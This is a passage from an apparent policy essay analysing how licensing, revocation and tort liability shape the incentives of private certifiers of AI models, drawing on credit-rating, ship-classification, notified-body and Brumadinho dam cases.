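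*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a rating agency that can build up a reputation for honesty and then exploit it. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. By this reasoning, an accounting firm that certifies AI as a sideline has more reason to stay honest, because it has a lot of other business to protect. A start-up that lives on fees from a few frontier developers might be strict until it has built a good reputation and then become lax.

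Certifiers' record also gives reason for doubt. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes that even the most established certifiers have repeatedly been accused of self-dealing, laxity and collusion, although in theory repeat business makes them nearly infallible. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) similarly point out that the outside firms companies hire for compliance work have a revenue motive.

Reputation disciplines a certifier only if the people who choose the certifier want accuracy. Ball expects that they will, because developers need the trust of corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, and thinks this could matter far more to developers than an ordinary government fine. The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, observes that people who buy a building want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down, but that some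 AI buyers may be happy with minimal oversight because they don't bear all the risk. Ball's argument is plausible for faults that hurt the customer, such as leaked data, but weaker for harms to other people, such as when a model helps a stranger attack a power grid.

### What revocation does in Ball's scheme

Revocation is meant to deal with lax certifiers directly. Ball imagines two developers, A and B, that both seek certificates from the most lenient certifier. B's model is poorly overseen and causes a major harm. The commission finds the certifier negligent and revokes its licence. Both developers then lose their safe harbor, even if A did nothing wrong. Developers should anticipate this and choose a stricter certifier, so the lenient one should attract no clients.

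Whether A would leave depends on the chance of revocation and the amounts at stake. Suppose the lenient certifier saves A $500,000, and losing the safe harbor would cost A $20 million. A should leave only if the chance of revocation is above 2.5%. If the certifier has ten clients, each with a 0.1% chance of a disaster, the chance of revocation is about 1%, so A stays. A has even less reason to leave if it could get a new certificate elsewhere within weeks.

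The licence may do more to change the certifier's own behaviour. Suppose the certifier from the earlier example, with its $50 million, also has a licence worth $200 million in future profits. As before, its lax work adds a 0.1% chance of harm and its victims always win in court. Suppose too that the commission always revokes the licence after a harm of $50 million or more. This simplifies the trigger, since Ball's commission would revoke a licence for negligence or misfeasance, not for harm of a certain size.

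| Size of the harm | Society's expected loss | Certifier's expected loss from lawsuits | Certifier's expected loss from lawsuits and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $50 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| $500 million | $500,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| $5 billion | $5 million | $50,000 | $250,000 |

The certifier stands to lose the same $250 million from any harm of $50 million or more. The threat of revocation therefore makes it more careful, but not in proportion to the harm. It will now buy the $200,000 test that it refused when it faced only lawsuits, even if the possible harm is $50 million and the test reduces expected harm by only $50,000. But it would refuse a $1 million test that removed the risk of a $5 billion harm, although that test would reduce expected harm by $5 million.

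The threat of losing a licence also doesn't correct the certifier's choice among risks. In the earlier example, the certifier had time to remove either a 0.2% chance of a $50 million harm or a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion harm, and it chose to remove the smaller harm. When it could also lose its licence, it expects to lose $500,000 from the smaller harm and $250,000 from the larger, so it still works on the smaller harm and has more money at stake in that choice than before.

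These figures assume that victims can sue the certifier. If they can't, the certifier stands to lose only its $200 million licence, and its expected loss of $200,000 equals the price of the first test.

### Revoking a licence before a disaster

A commission can revoke a certifier's licence for bad work that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas a lawsuit requires someone who has suffered harm. This is probably the best argument for revocation as a check on rare catastrophes, including those that would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

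In the earlier testing example, each round of testing cost $100,000 and halved a 0.1% chance of disaster, and five rounds were efficient for a $5 billion harm. Suppose the commission requires five rounds but checks the work only after a disaster. If the certifier buys one round, it pays $100,000 and expects to lose another $125,000 from lawsuits and lost business. It buys only one round because that total of $225,000 is much less than the $500,000 cost of all five.

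Suppose instead that the commission inspects certifiers regularly and revokes the licence of any that fell short of its standard. If the chance of being caught is 1%, a certifier that skimps expects to lose $2 million. Any chance above 0.25% makes five rounds cheaper than none. The penalty is still fixed, but the certifier now takes more care when the potential harm is larger, because the commission's standard demands more. Negligence law works in much the same way, except that here the certifier can be penalised even if no disaster happens.

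Several proposals include inspections of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an oversight body check a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, evaluations with especially serious consequences, and cases that drew credible complaints. The mix makes sense because random checks alone would rarely reach the few systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

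The inspector still has to recognise bad work. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. An inspector could count rounds of testing, but would find it much harder to judge whether they were the right tests. If the standard covers only paperwork, certifiers will keep good paperwork whether or not their testing is good.

### Smaller penalties for smaller failures

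Regulators have options between doing nothing and closing a certifier down. Hadfield and Clark would let governments suspend licences or attach conditions to them. Kalkar and colleagues propose responses that become stricter as the failures become more serious. A certifier with minor problems gets a deadline to correct them, and one that reached unsupported conclusions has to redo the analysis at its own expense. A certifier with serious or repeated failures gets no new assignments and faces a review that can end in the loss of its status.

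The penalties in this ladder depend on the quality of the work. A government could also tie penalties to the size of the harm, with a one-year suspension after $50 million, five years after $500 million and permanent revocation after $5 billion. If the $200 million licence earns $20 million a year and the certifier discounts at 10%, those penalties cost it about $18 million, $76 million and $200 million. The penalty therefore rises only about elevenfold when the harm rises a hundredfold.

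That is closer to calibration, but only because the penalties for smaller harms are softer, since the certifier can't lose more than its whole licence. Counting its $50 million in assets, it would now lose about $126 million after a $500 million harm. Its expected loss is therefore $126,000, so it no longer buys the $200,000 test, even though the test is worth its price to society. In practice the steps may also be less even than they look, since clients might never return after a one-year suspension.

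### Whether a government would dare

Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But the threat will have less effect on a certifier that doubts the commission will carry it out. In the example with a fixed trigger, the certifier buys the $200,000 test only if it puts the chance of losing its licence after a disaster at 75% or more. At 25%, it has $100 million at stake and an expected loss of $100,000, so it doesn't buy the test.

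Scholl finds reason for such doubt in accounting. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers, but governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because the market is already concentrated. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000.

If a commission hesitates to strip many important companies of protection at once, developers might do the opposite of what Ball expects and choose the certifier with the most and largest clients, however lax it is, because its clients are the least likely to lose protection.

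A government would probably find it easier to revoke a licence after a worse disaster, when the public demanded it. The expected penalty would then rise somewhat with the harm, but only until revocation was certain. This gives some support to the claim in the 2025 exchange that a private regulator would be especially careful about major harms.

To prevent any one regulator from dominating, Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easier to switch regulators. Easy switching would let a government close a bad certifier without leaving its clients uncertified, which makes the threat of closure more believable. But those clients would also lose less from the closure, so they would have less reason to avoid a lax certifier in the first place. Easier switching therefore strengthens one part of Ball's mechanism, the certifier's fear of revocation, while weakening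 the other, developers' avoidance of lax certifiers.

### Regulatory markets

In Hadfield and Clark's version, unlike in Ball's, the government sets the goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators find ways to meet it. They must do so to keep their licences, so they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than strictness. Developers have to take part, so the scheme doesn't need a safe harbor to attract them and can leave their fear of lawsuits in place.

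Outcome targets work best for harms that happen often enough to count. A government can measure how many crashes a year involve the cars each regulator oversees. But when a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, a good regulator and a terrible one will usually both have a perfect record. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which is difficult because governments are short of expertise, the problem that led Hadfield and Clark to propose private regulators.

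They acknowledge several ways the model could fail. Private regulators might help their clients cheat, or there might be too few AI companies to support a competitive market. Governments might neglect oversight, as the Federal Aviation Administration did before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They reply that the government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that competing regulators would have a motive to expose each other's cheating. This reply is more convincing for industries with a thousand companies than for frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading developers.

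Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled how a government should pay such regulators. Each regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. Being high-quality costs one unit more. In the main example, a high-quality regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a low-quality one never does. Companies see which kind of regulator they face and then decide how safe to be. Over time, regulators and companies tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

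Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they caught did not work in the model. Companies behaved safely under a good regulator, so it caught nobody, earned no bounty and could not recover the extra cost of higher quality. Regulators therefore stopped investing in quality, and companies stayed unsafe even when society would have wanted them to be careful.

Bova and colleagues call the better scheme vigilant incentives. It pays every regulator, then takes the money back from those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good regulator facing these companies gains 0.2, while a bad one gains nothing. Many regulators then chose to regulate well, but some didn't, partly because companies sometimes became safe out of habit and regulators grew complacent until unsafe behaviour returned.

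A revocable licence resembles a vigilant incentive because the certifier keeps earning from it until the government finds a serious failure. The model therefore supports the idea that the threat of revocation gives certifiers a reason to be competent. It can't show that a regulator would take ten times as much care over a harm ten times as large, because it assumes a fixed payment for each company and treats regulators as either good or bad. Bova and colleagues do allow for more generous payments where outsiders bear large harms, so a government could roughly match the incentive to the harm by paying more for oversight of more dangerous kinds of system. Their result also depends on the government finding out what regulators missed.

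### The licence is worth only what lawsuits make it worth

In Ball's scheme, a certifier's licence is valuable because developers want protection from lawsuits. If developers stopped fearing lawsuits, they would pay less for certificates. The $200 million licence would then lose much of its value, and the threat of revoking it would be much weaker.

The developers Leicht worries about, who expect their next system to transform the world, are the extreme case. Leicht thinks such cases are rare but include many of the worst outcomes. Ball's private bodies would have little basis for confronting these developers before release. Leicht also fears that the government's own expertise would decline while private bodies handled the everyday work.

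Leicht also notes that the scheme gives lawmakers a reason to leave tort law unreformed, because developers will join only if they fear ordinary tort liability. Ball wants to spare developers what Leicht's essay calls a casino of seemingly random liability, yet the scheme depends on that threat remaining. A legislature that made verdicts more predictable and less frightening would also weaken the certifiers' incentive.

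National security concerns could also weaken the threat of losing a licence. A government might exempt models it considers strategically important, which are likely to include some of the most dangerous ones. Or it might require certifiers to meet expensive security standards, which in Leicht's view would make it much harder for new certifiers to enter the market. With fewer certifiers, revoking any one licence would be more disruptive.

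### Who chooses the certifier

Scholl mainly objects that developers choose and pay the certifiers, so certifiers will compete on speed and cost and provide only the minimum safety the government demands. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked one credit rating agency's rating could go to a more lenient agency. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while any penalty for laxity was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten the agency's survival. Delay weakens the threat of revocation just as it weakens the threat of damages. At a 10% discount rate, losing a $200 million licence in ten years is equivalent to losing about $77 million today.

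Scholl stresses that the government had certified the rating agencies, just as it would certify AI verifiers. Hadfield and Clark attribute the same failure to the law shielding the agencies from liability for their errors and to the lack of formal government oversight. Both accounts can be true, because official recognition without supervision brings a certifier customers while requiring little of it. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against schemes with weak commissions than against a scheme that inspects certifiers often and closes bad ones, though it is uncertain whether any government would run one that way.

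Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for certifiers, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. One possible answer comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who propose that developers pay into a common fund and that an independent administrator choose, assign and pay the certifiers. If the administrator gave more work to certifiers that did well in inspections, they could still compete, but they would be trying to satisfy an administrator who wants accurate results.

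This would remove the reward for pleasing a client but would not change what the certifier loses in a disaster. An assigned certifier with $50 million in assets and a $200 million licence still saves $1 million by skipping the larger test, and still has $250 million at stake whether the disaster costs $50 million or $5 billion.

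## Law: when victims can recover from a certifier

The worked examples assumed that victims of a false pass can sue the certifier and win. To win a negligence claim, a victim must first show that the certifier owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect them. Judges decide this before a jury considers how careless the certifier was. Without a duty, *p* is zero and the size of the harm is irrelevant. Courts have sometimes refused to find a duty because the resulting liability would be too large, which is the opposite of what a calibrated penalty requires.

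### Services that protect someone else

Strangers who suffer physical injury probably have their best chance under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that many state courts follow. The Kansas Court of Appeals, in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, sets out the rule. It covers anyone who performs a service for a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If carelessness in the service leads to physical harm, the third person can recover, provided that one of these conditions also holds:

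- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The defendant had taken on a duty that the client owed to the third person.
- The harm occurred because the client or the third person relied on the service.

Courts have applied this idea to insurers and safety inspectors. In 1964, the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable for injuries that followed a free service it had performed carelessly. In *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), another suit against an insurer, the Supreme Court of Georgia adopted section 324A and called it the majority rule. California's rule on safety consultants is the closest parallel to certifiers. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, a consultant hired by an employer there can owe the employees a duty even without fully taking over the employer's safety obligations.

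Such claims can still fail on their facts. *Torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014) describes a Vermont suit by a woman whose husband died when his forklift tipped over at work. She argued that the insurer Sentry had inspected the workplace carelessly and missed the danger of unapproved towing attachments, but the court ruled for Sentry.

An AI certifier could contest each condition. Missing a fault arguably doesn't increase the danger, so victims would have to show that the certificate did. That should be easier in a mandatory scheme than in Ball's voluntary one, where the developer could have released the model without a certificate. Victims might have a stronger case on reliance if the developer had cut its own testing because it expected the certifier to do the work. The remaining condition is that the certifier took on a duty the developer owed to the victims. Because the safe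 harbor prevents victims from suing the developer, a court would have to decide whether the developer still owed them that duty.

If a claim succeeds, section 324A keeps liability proportional to harm. It doesn't tie damages to the certifier's fee or reduce them when there are many victims. A false pass that injures 500 people creates a hundred times as many claims as one that injures five, and the amount the certifier stands to pay rises with them until it runs out of money.

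### People who trusted the certificate

A certificate is also a statement, and someone who relies on a careless false statement may have a claim for negligent misrepresentation. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.*, a woman bought shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval, then slipped and fell while wearing them. She alleged that the publisher had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all, and the California Court of Appeal (1969) allowed her to sue. Under the rule as Casebriefs' *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* summarises it, a party who endorses a product for its own economic gain may be liable to a buyer who relies on the endorsement and is injured because the product is not as described.

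Few plaintiffs have benefited from the rule in *Hanberry*. When the California Court of Appeal decided *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), *Hanberry* was still the only reported California decision holding a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. The rule protects buyers who saw the seal, but a person whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack has probably never heard of the certifier.

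Reliance matters even more when the loss is purely financial. The leading American case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added more than $700,000 of fictitious sales to the books, and the auditors never checked the entry against the invoices. Ultramares lent Stern money relying on the certificate, lost the money, and won a jury verdict of $187,576.

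Chief Judge Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit negligent. But he feared that a single overlooked forgery could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* explains that he limited liability for an honest blunder to the parties to the contract.

Cardozo had to distinguish *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which the same court had made a public weigher compensate a buyer of beans for a false weight, even though the seller had ordered the weighing. The weigher knew who the buyer was and sent the buyer a copy of the certificate. The whole purpose of the weighing was to inform that buyer, whereas Touche's audit was mainly for Stern's use.

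Suppose an auditor prepares a certificate for one named lender, who loses $1 million by relying on it. Under *Glanzer*, the auditor owes $1 million. If the client shows the same certificate to 99 other lenders and each loses $1 million, the harm is $100 million, but under *Ultramares* the auditor still owes only the first lender. The share of the harm that the auditor pays for falls from 100% to 1%. The same problem would arise with a public certificate for an AI model, because thousands of businesses might rely on it when buying access.

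Cardozo treated fraud differently, holding that Touche owed lenders and investors a duty to avoid it, and that fraud includes claiming knowledge one doesn't have. A certifier that says it ran a test it never ran could therefore be liable to a much wider group than one that ran the test badly. Unlike liability for carelessness, liability for fraud can keep growing with the number of people who relied on the certificate.

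### A blackout in New York

*Ultramares* concerned financial losses caused by words, and Cardozo contrasted it with cases in which a manufacturer creates a physical danger. But the same court later used a similar argument against a man who had been physically injured. On July 13, 1977, a failure at the utility Consolidated Edison left most of New York City without power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, who was 77, had no running water because his building's pump was electric. On the second day he went down to the basement for water and fell on the dark, defective stairs.

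In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals rejected a tenant's claim against Con Edison for an injury on his building's stairs during a blackout. Strauss had a contract with the utility for electricity in his apartment, but his landlord had the contract for the stairs. The court held that when a blackout affects a city of several million people, public policy should limit the utility's liability for injuries in a building's common areas to people who have a contract with it. It ruled this way even though a jury in another case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent. The court said that courts must protect defendants from "crushing exposure to liability".

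This reasoning reverses calibration, because a larger number of possible victims weakened each victim's claim. A utility that blacked out one apartment building could not have made the same argument about several million people. The rule may now depend less on scale. New York Appellate Digest's *Electricity-Supplier (Con Edison) Did Not Owe a Duty of Care* reports a later appeal in which a man who fell in a common area during a power outage lost for the same reason. It states the rule without mentioning the size of the outage. Under that version, tenants in his position cannot recover from the utility, regardless of how many there are.

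A certifier's only contract is normally with the developer. If courts extended *Strauss* to certifiers, almost everyone hurt in a large disaster would have no claim against the certifier because they had no contract with it. It is uncertain whether courts would do so, because they are more willing to impose liability for creating a danger than for failing to provide a service, and wrongly passing a system has elements of both.

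### Ships and their surveyors

Classification societies offer a closer comparison. In February 1986, cracks appeared in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, which was carrying lead and zinc from South America to Europe. A surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock. When the owners objected, he allowed the ship to sail with temporary repairs, and it sank a week later.

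The cargo was worth more than $6 million. Maritime law limited the shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage, so the cargo owners settled with the shipowner for about $500,000 and sued the society for the remaining amount, about $5.7 million. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had caused the loss and that the danger to the cargo was foreseeable. It still ruled, by four to one, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

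According to a summary of the ruling, *Marc Rich and Co Ag v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd*, the court decided as it did partly because the damage was indirect and the cargo owners had had no contact with the society. They had relied on the shipowner to keep the vessel seaworthy. Lord Steyn, who wrote for the majority, contrasted this with a surveyor who carelessly drops a lit cigarette into a combustible cargo. The owners of that cargo might have a strong claim because the surveyor would have caused the damage directly.

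Lord Lloyd, dissenting, saw no sensible difference between a surveyor and a ship repairer. If a fitter secures a cover with too few bolts and seawater ruins the cargo, the fitter's employer is liable. Lloyd saw no reason for the surveyor to escape liability if he had told the fitter that four bolts would do instead of six. He also thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives depended on his decision. The society's lawyer was inclined to accept this but did not formally concede it, so injured people may have a claim in England where cargo owners do not.

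For cargo, the ruling doesn't make exposure shrink as harm grows. The society's share is zero whether the owners lose $6,000 or $6 million.

The size of the claim mattered more directly in the American case of the *Sundancer*, a cruise ship that hit a rock off British Columbia in 1984. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had issued the ship's certificates less than two weeks earlier. Its surveyors had missed that a watertight bulkhead had two holes and that the waste-water pipes lacked valves. These defects let water spread from the flooded compartments to the others. The owner, which had paid ABS $85,000, sought $264 million in actual and punitive damages.

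The Second Circuit rejected the whole claim in *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993). Some of the certificates were legally required, and ABS had issued them on behalf of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered. Bahamian law gave immunity from suit to anyone acting for the government in good faith. A legislature could give similar immunity to AI certifiers that the state licenses, which would protect them however large the harm, unless they acted in bad faith.

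The immunity did not cover the private certificate that the owner needed for insurance. For that certificate, the court treated the gap between the fee and the claim as strong evidence that the parties did not intend ABS to bear such a risk. It added that the classification industry "could not continue to exist under such terms". The most important reason, in the court's view, was probably that the owner controlled the ship and had a duty to keep it seaworthy.

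The argument about the fee becomes a stronger argument against liability as the harm grows, which is the opposite of calibration. An inspection fee stays much the same whether the later claim is for $1 million or $264 million, so the gap between fee and claim widens with the harm. The $264 million claim was about 3,100 times the fee, although the opinion ends by putting the ratio at 700.

The argument is also partly circular, since inspectors charge low fees because they don't expect to pay for disasters. If each inspection carried a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $264 million payment, ABS would need an extra $26,400 per ship, raising its fee by about a third. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would need an extra $264,000, which many owners might refuse to pay. The court didn't estimate the chance, so its claim about the industry's survival is hard to assess.

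The Second Circuit expressly distinguished the shipowner from an injured third party who relied on a certificate. It cited *Glanzer* and *Ultramares* as cases that had approved such claims, although *Ultramares* had rejected the negligence claim. After the tanker *Prestige* sank in 2002 and spilled oil on the Spanish coast, Spain sued ABS. Spain conceded that classification societies should be exempt from liability for negligence and argued only that ABS had been reckless. In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the Second Circuit found too little evidence of recklessness and declined to decide whether a society can owe a coastal nation any duty.

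### Injury, property damage and lost income

*Strauss* and the *Nicholas H* show that victims can't always recover even for physical harm, and purely financial losses are subject to a further restriction. In American maritime cases, the Second Circuit bars recovery for economic loss from unintentional wrongs unless the plaintiff's own property was physically damaged. New York courts have reached similar results on land. In a case cited in *Strauss*, hourly workers at a car plant could not recover the day's pay they lost when an explosion cut the plant's power.

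Section 324A also covers only physical harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that physical injury and property damage make up 80% of the harm from a $50 million AI accident but only 10% of the harm from a $5 billion one, because the larger accident mostly halts payments and trade. Victims could recover $40 million in the smaller case and $500 million in the larger, so recoverable damages would be only 12.5 times as large for 100 times the harm.

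### The European ruling on notified bodies

In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies check some products before manufacturers can sell them. Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French authorities found that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone. The manufacturer became insolvent, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had audited its quality system. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had looked at the delivery notes and invoices.

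The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that, under the medical devices directive that applied at the time, a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

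The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, which helps victims who need to show that the rules were meant to benefit them. But it left the conditions for liability to national law. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, read this as sending the question of direct liability firmly back to national courts. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French commercial court had already held in 2013 that TÜV Rheinland was liable even if the manufacturer had systematically deceived it, while every German court that had considered the matter had ruled the other way.

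Under the standard of care that the Court of Justice described, a certifier must act on evidence of even a minor fault, but it has no general obligation to look for faults without such evidence, even catastrophic ones. This standard is poorly suited to dangers that may give no warning before the first disaster, and it gives certifiers another reason not to look closely.

### Caps, indemnities and shares of fault

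Even where a court finds that a certifier owes a duty, a contract can limit what the certifier has to pay. If the contract caps the developer's claims at $1 million, the certifier owes the developer at most $1 million, whether the developer loses $5 million or $500 million. Such a cap shouldn't normally affect whatever claim the general law gives a bystander who never agreed to it. Lord Lloyd's dissent in *Marc Rich* discusses cases that follow the same logic, in which stevedores who damaged cargo could not rely on limits in the shipping contract because they were not parties to it.

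An indemnity is a developer's promise to reimburse the certifier for what the certifier has to pay victims. Suppose the certifier has $50 million, and the developer has $1 billion and no safe harbor. After a $40 million harm, the certifier pays the victims and the developer reimburses it in full. After a $5 billion harm, the developer is bankrupt and can't reimburse the certifier, so the certifier loses all $50 million. With the indemnity, the certifier therefore loses nothing from ordinary harms and loses the same amount from the largest harms, however large they are.

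If the developer has a safe harbor, it still has its $1 billion after the disaster and can honour the indemnity. Victims could then sue the certifier and indirectly recover some of the money that the safe harbor was meant to protect. Developers would have good reason to refuse an unlimited indemnity, and legislators who want victims to be able to sue certifiers would need to decide whether to allow unlimited indemnities.

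Courts must also divide damages when several parties are at fault. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Lord Lloyd cites an English case in which one ship was a quarter to blame for a collision, so the owners of cargo on the other ship could recover from the first only a quarter of their contribution to the rescue costs. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full amount from any defendant, who may then claim the other defendants' shares if they have money left.

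In this invented example, the developer is 90% at fault and has $100 million, while the certifier is 10% at fault and has $50 million. Neither has a safe harbor or an indemnity. The table shows how much the certifier ends up losing.

| Size of the harm | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
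| $150 million | $15 million | $50 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |

Under several liability, the certifier pays 10% of the harm until its money runs out, so what it pays stays proportional to the harm up to $500 million. Joint and several liability gives the same result while the developer can pay. Once the developer can't, the certifier has to cover the shortfall, and a harm one and a half times as large costs it five times as much. That gives the certifier a strong reason to worry about harms that would bankrupt the developer, but its money runs out at a smaller harm than under several liability.

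Misuse could greatly reduce a certifier's share of damages under several liability. If a criminal uses a certified model in an attack and the law lets a jury assign fault to the criminal, the jury might assign only 2% to the certifier. Victims would then collect 2% of their damages from the certifier and probably very little from the criminal.

### The case for limiting liability

The best defence of these limits is that a certifier's small mistake can have enormous consequences. Touche's junior accountant failed to check one entry. If every lender in New York could have sued over it, the damages would have been out of all proportion to the mistake and the fee. The theory of judgment-proof defendants also supports the limits, since claims beyond a certifier's assets don't make it any more careful. And if Hamdani is right about prices, heavy exposure could drive sound clients away.

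But these are reasons to limit total damages, and courts have often removed the duty altogether instead. That also removes the certifier's reason to prevent harms it could have paid for. A lower-court opinion in *Strauss v Belle Realty Co* argued that the utility Con Edison could fairly easily have prevented the blackout and that a duty would have required only slight care.

Lord Lloyd doubted that liability would ruin classification societies. The executive vice-president of Nippon Kaiji Kyokai had questioned whether the society could survive claims like the one over the *Nicholas H*, but Lloyd noted that ABS had earned $11 million on revenue of $122 million in 1990. Nobody had shown that societies lacked insurance or what more of it would cost. Lloyd also mentioned marine salvors, whom the House of Lords had held fully liable for their employees' negligence. Four years later, rule changes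 gave salvors the same kind of liability limit that shipowners had. Under such a limit, the penalty rises with the harm up to the cap and stays flat above it, whereas a finding of no duty removes the penalty for every harm.

The defence is also more convincing for some victims than others. A lender can order its own audit, charge more interest or refuse the loan, and a cargo owner can insure the cargo. The crew of the *Nicholas H* had far less protection against a careless surveyor, and bystanders to an AI disaster would have almost none.

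## What certifiers paid after large failures

A certifier that owes a duty of care may have to pay victims, but the amount depends on what they can prove, which company in a corporate group they can reach, and how long both sides keep litigating. Eight failures since 1999 give some idea of the amounts. The Brumadinho dam collapse deserves the closest attention because Brazilian investigators explained their reasoning on both the certificate and the fine.

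### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. It released more than 13 million cubic metres of waste, according to *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The death toll usually cited is 272, which includes two unborn children. The mining company Vale owned the dam, and the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection group, had declared it stable four months before the collapse.

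Brazilian rules gave the certifier a good deal of power. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that a dam's owner had to send the mining regulator an outside auditor's declaration of stability twice a year or stop operating the dam.

Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, investigated the subsidiary under a law against corruption and other corporate wrongdoing. CGU's *Relatório Final* centres on the dam's safety factor, which is the forces holding the dam together divided by the forces pulling it apart. A dam with a factor below 1 should fail. The subsidiary calculated 1.09 for the case in which water can't drain out of the waste fast enough, which can make solid ground flow like a liquid. Regulations and good practice set minimums between 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the conditions.

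The subsidiary issued favourable declarations in June and September 2018 anyway. An engineer at another consultancy, Potamos, later told police that good practice called for 1.3 in this situation. He also said that the TÜV SÜD engineer who signed the declarations had told him he had to lower the minimum to 1.05 or the dam would not pass. The subsidiary rejects that account. Its defence, which CGU's *Nota Técnica nº 2449/2024* (2024) sets out at length, includes some serious points:

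- The Brazilian standard set no minimum for this kind of failure and left the judgment to the auditor, which the CGU's investigators accepted.
- For normal drainage, the dam scored 1.6 against a required 1.5.
- The subsidiary had used more cautious assumptions than earlier auditors. Had it wanted to deceive anyone, it could have copied theirs and reported a factor above 1.3.
- It gave Vale 17 safety recommendations, and Vale failed to carry out many of them.

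The investigators agreed that the assumptions were cautious, but thought that such a low result should have made the auditor more careful. They also argued that if the dam needed so much recommended work, the auditor should have refused the declaration until Vale did it, since an owner who already holds a favourable declaration can easily ignore advice.

The subsidiary says its only reward was contract fees at market rates. The investigators thought it also gained Vale's goodwill. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) describes a lawsuit that cites internal documents. According to those documents, employees warned in May 2018 that the company might lose contracts with Vale if it refused the declaration. A prosecutor quoted by Agência Brasil (2020) alleged that Vale systematically rewarded auditors who cooperated and barred those who objected from contracts. Vale had replaced another auditor,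 Tractebel, shortly before the June declaration. The subsidiary answers that companies change auditors all the time, and that it reported lower safety factors than Tractebel had.

The engineer who signed the declarations told police that Vale had pressured him. *Brazil's Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam* reports that Vale replied that the engineer was implicating himself.

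If the allegations are true, reputation worked backwards in this case, because the important client would have left after an honest refusal.

### A fine of R$18,210

In 2021 the CGU's investigators recommended fining the Brazilian subsidiary R$364,210, or 1% of its estimated yearly revenue. They also recommended fining a German sister company, TÜV SÜD Industrie Service, R$22.4 million, or 1.5% of its much larger estimated revenue, because they believed one of its employees had taken part in the decision.

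The CGU's lawyers found no substantial evidence against the German company and dropped it from the case. They rechecked the subsidiary's revenue and arrived at R$18.2 million, about half the earlier figure. CGU's *Despachos DIREP SIPRI calculo multa TUV SUD* sets the fine at 0.1% of that revenue, the lowest rate the law allows, or R$18,210.51. The CGU imposed the fine in November 2023. The news site Mercado&Consumo put the reduction at 99.9%. The subsidiary appealed, which suspended the fine, and in November 2024 CGU staff advised rejecting the appeal.

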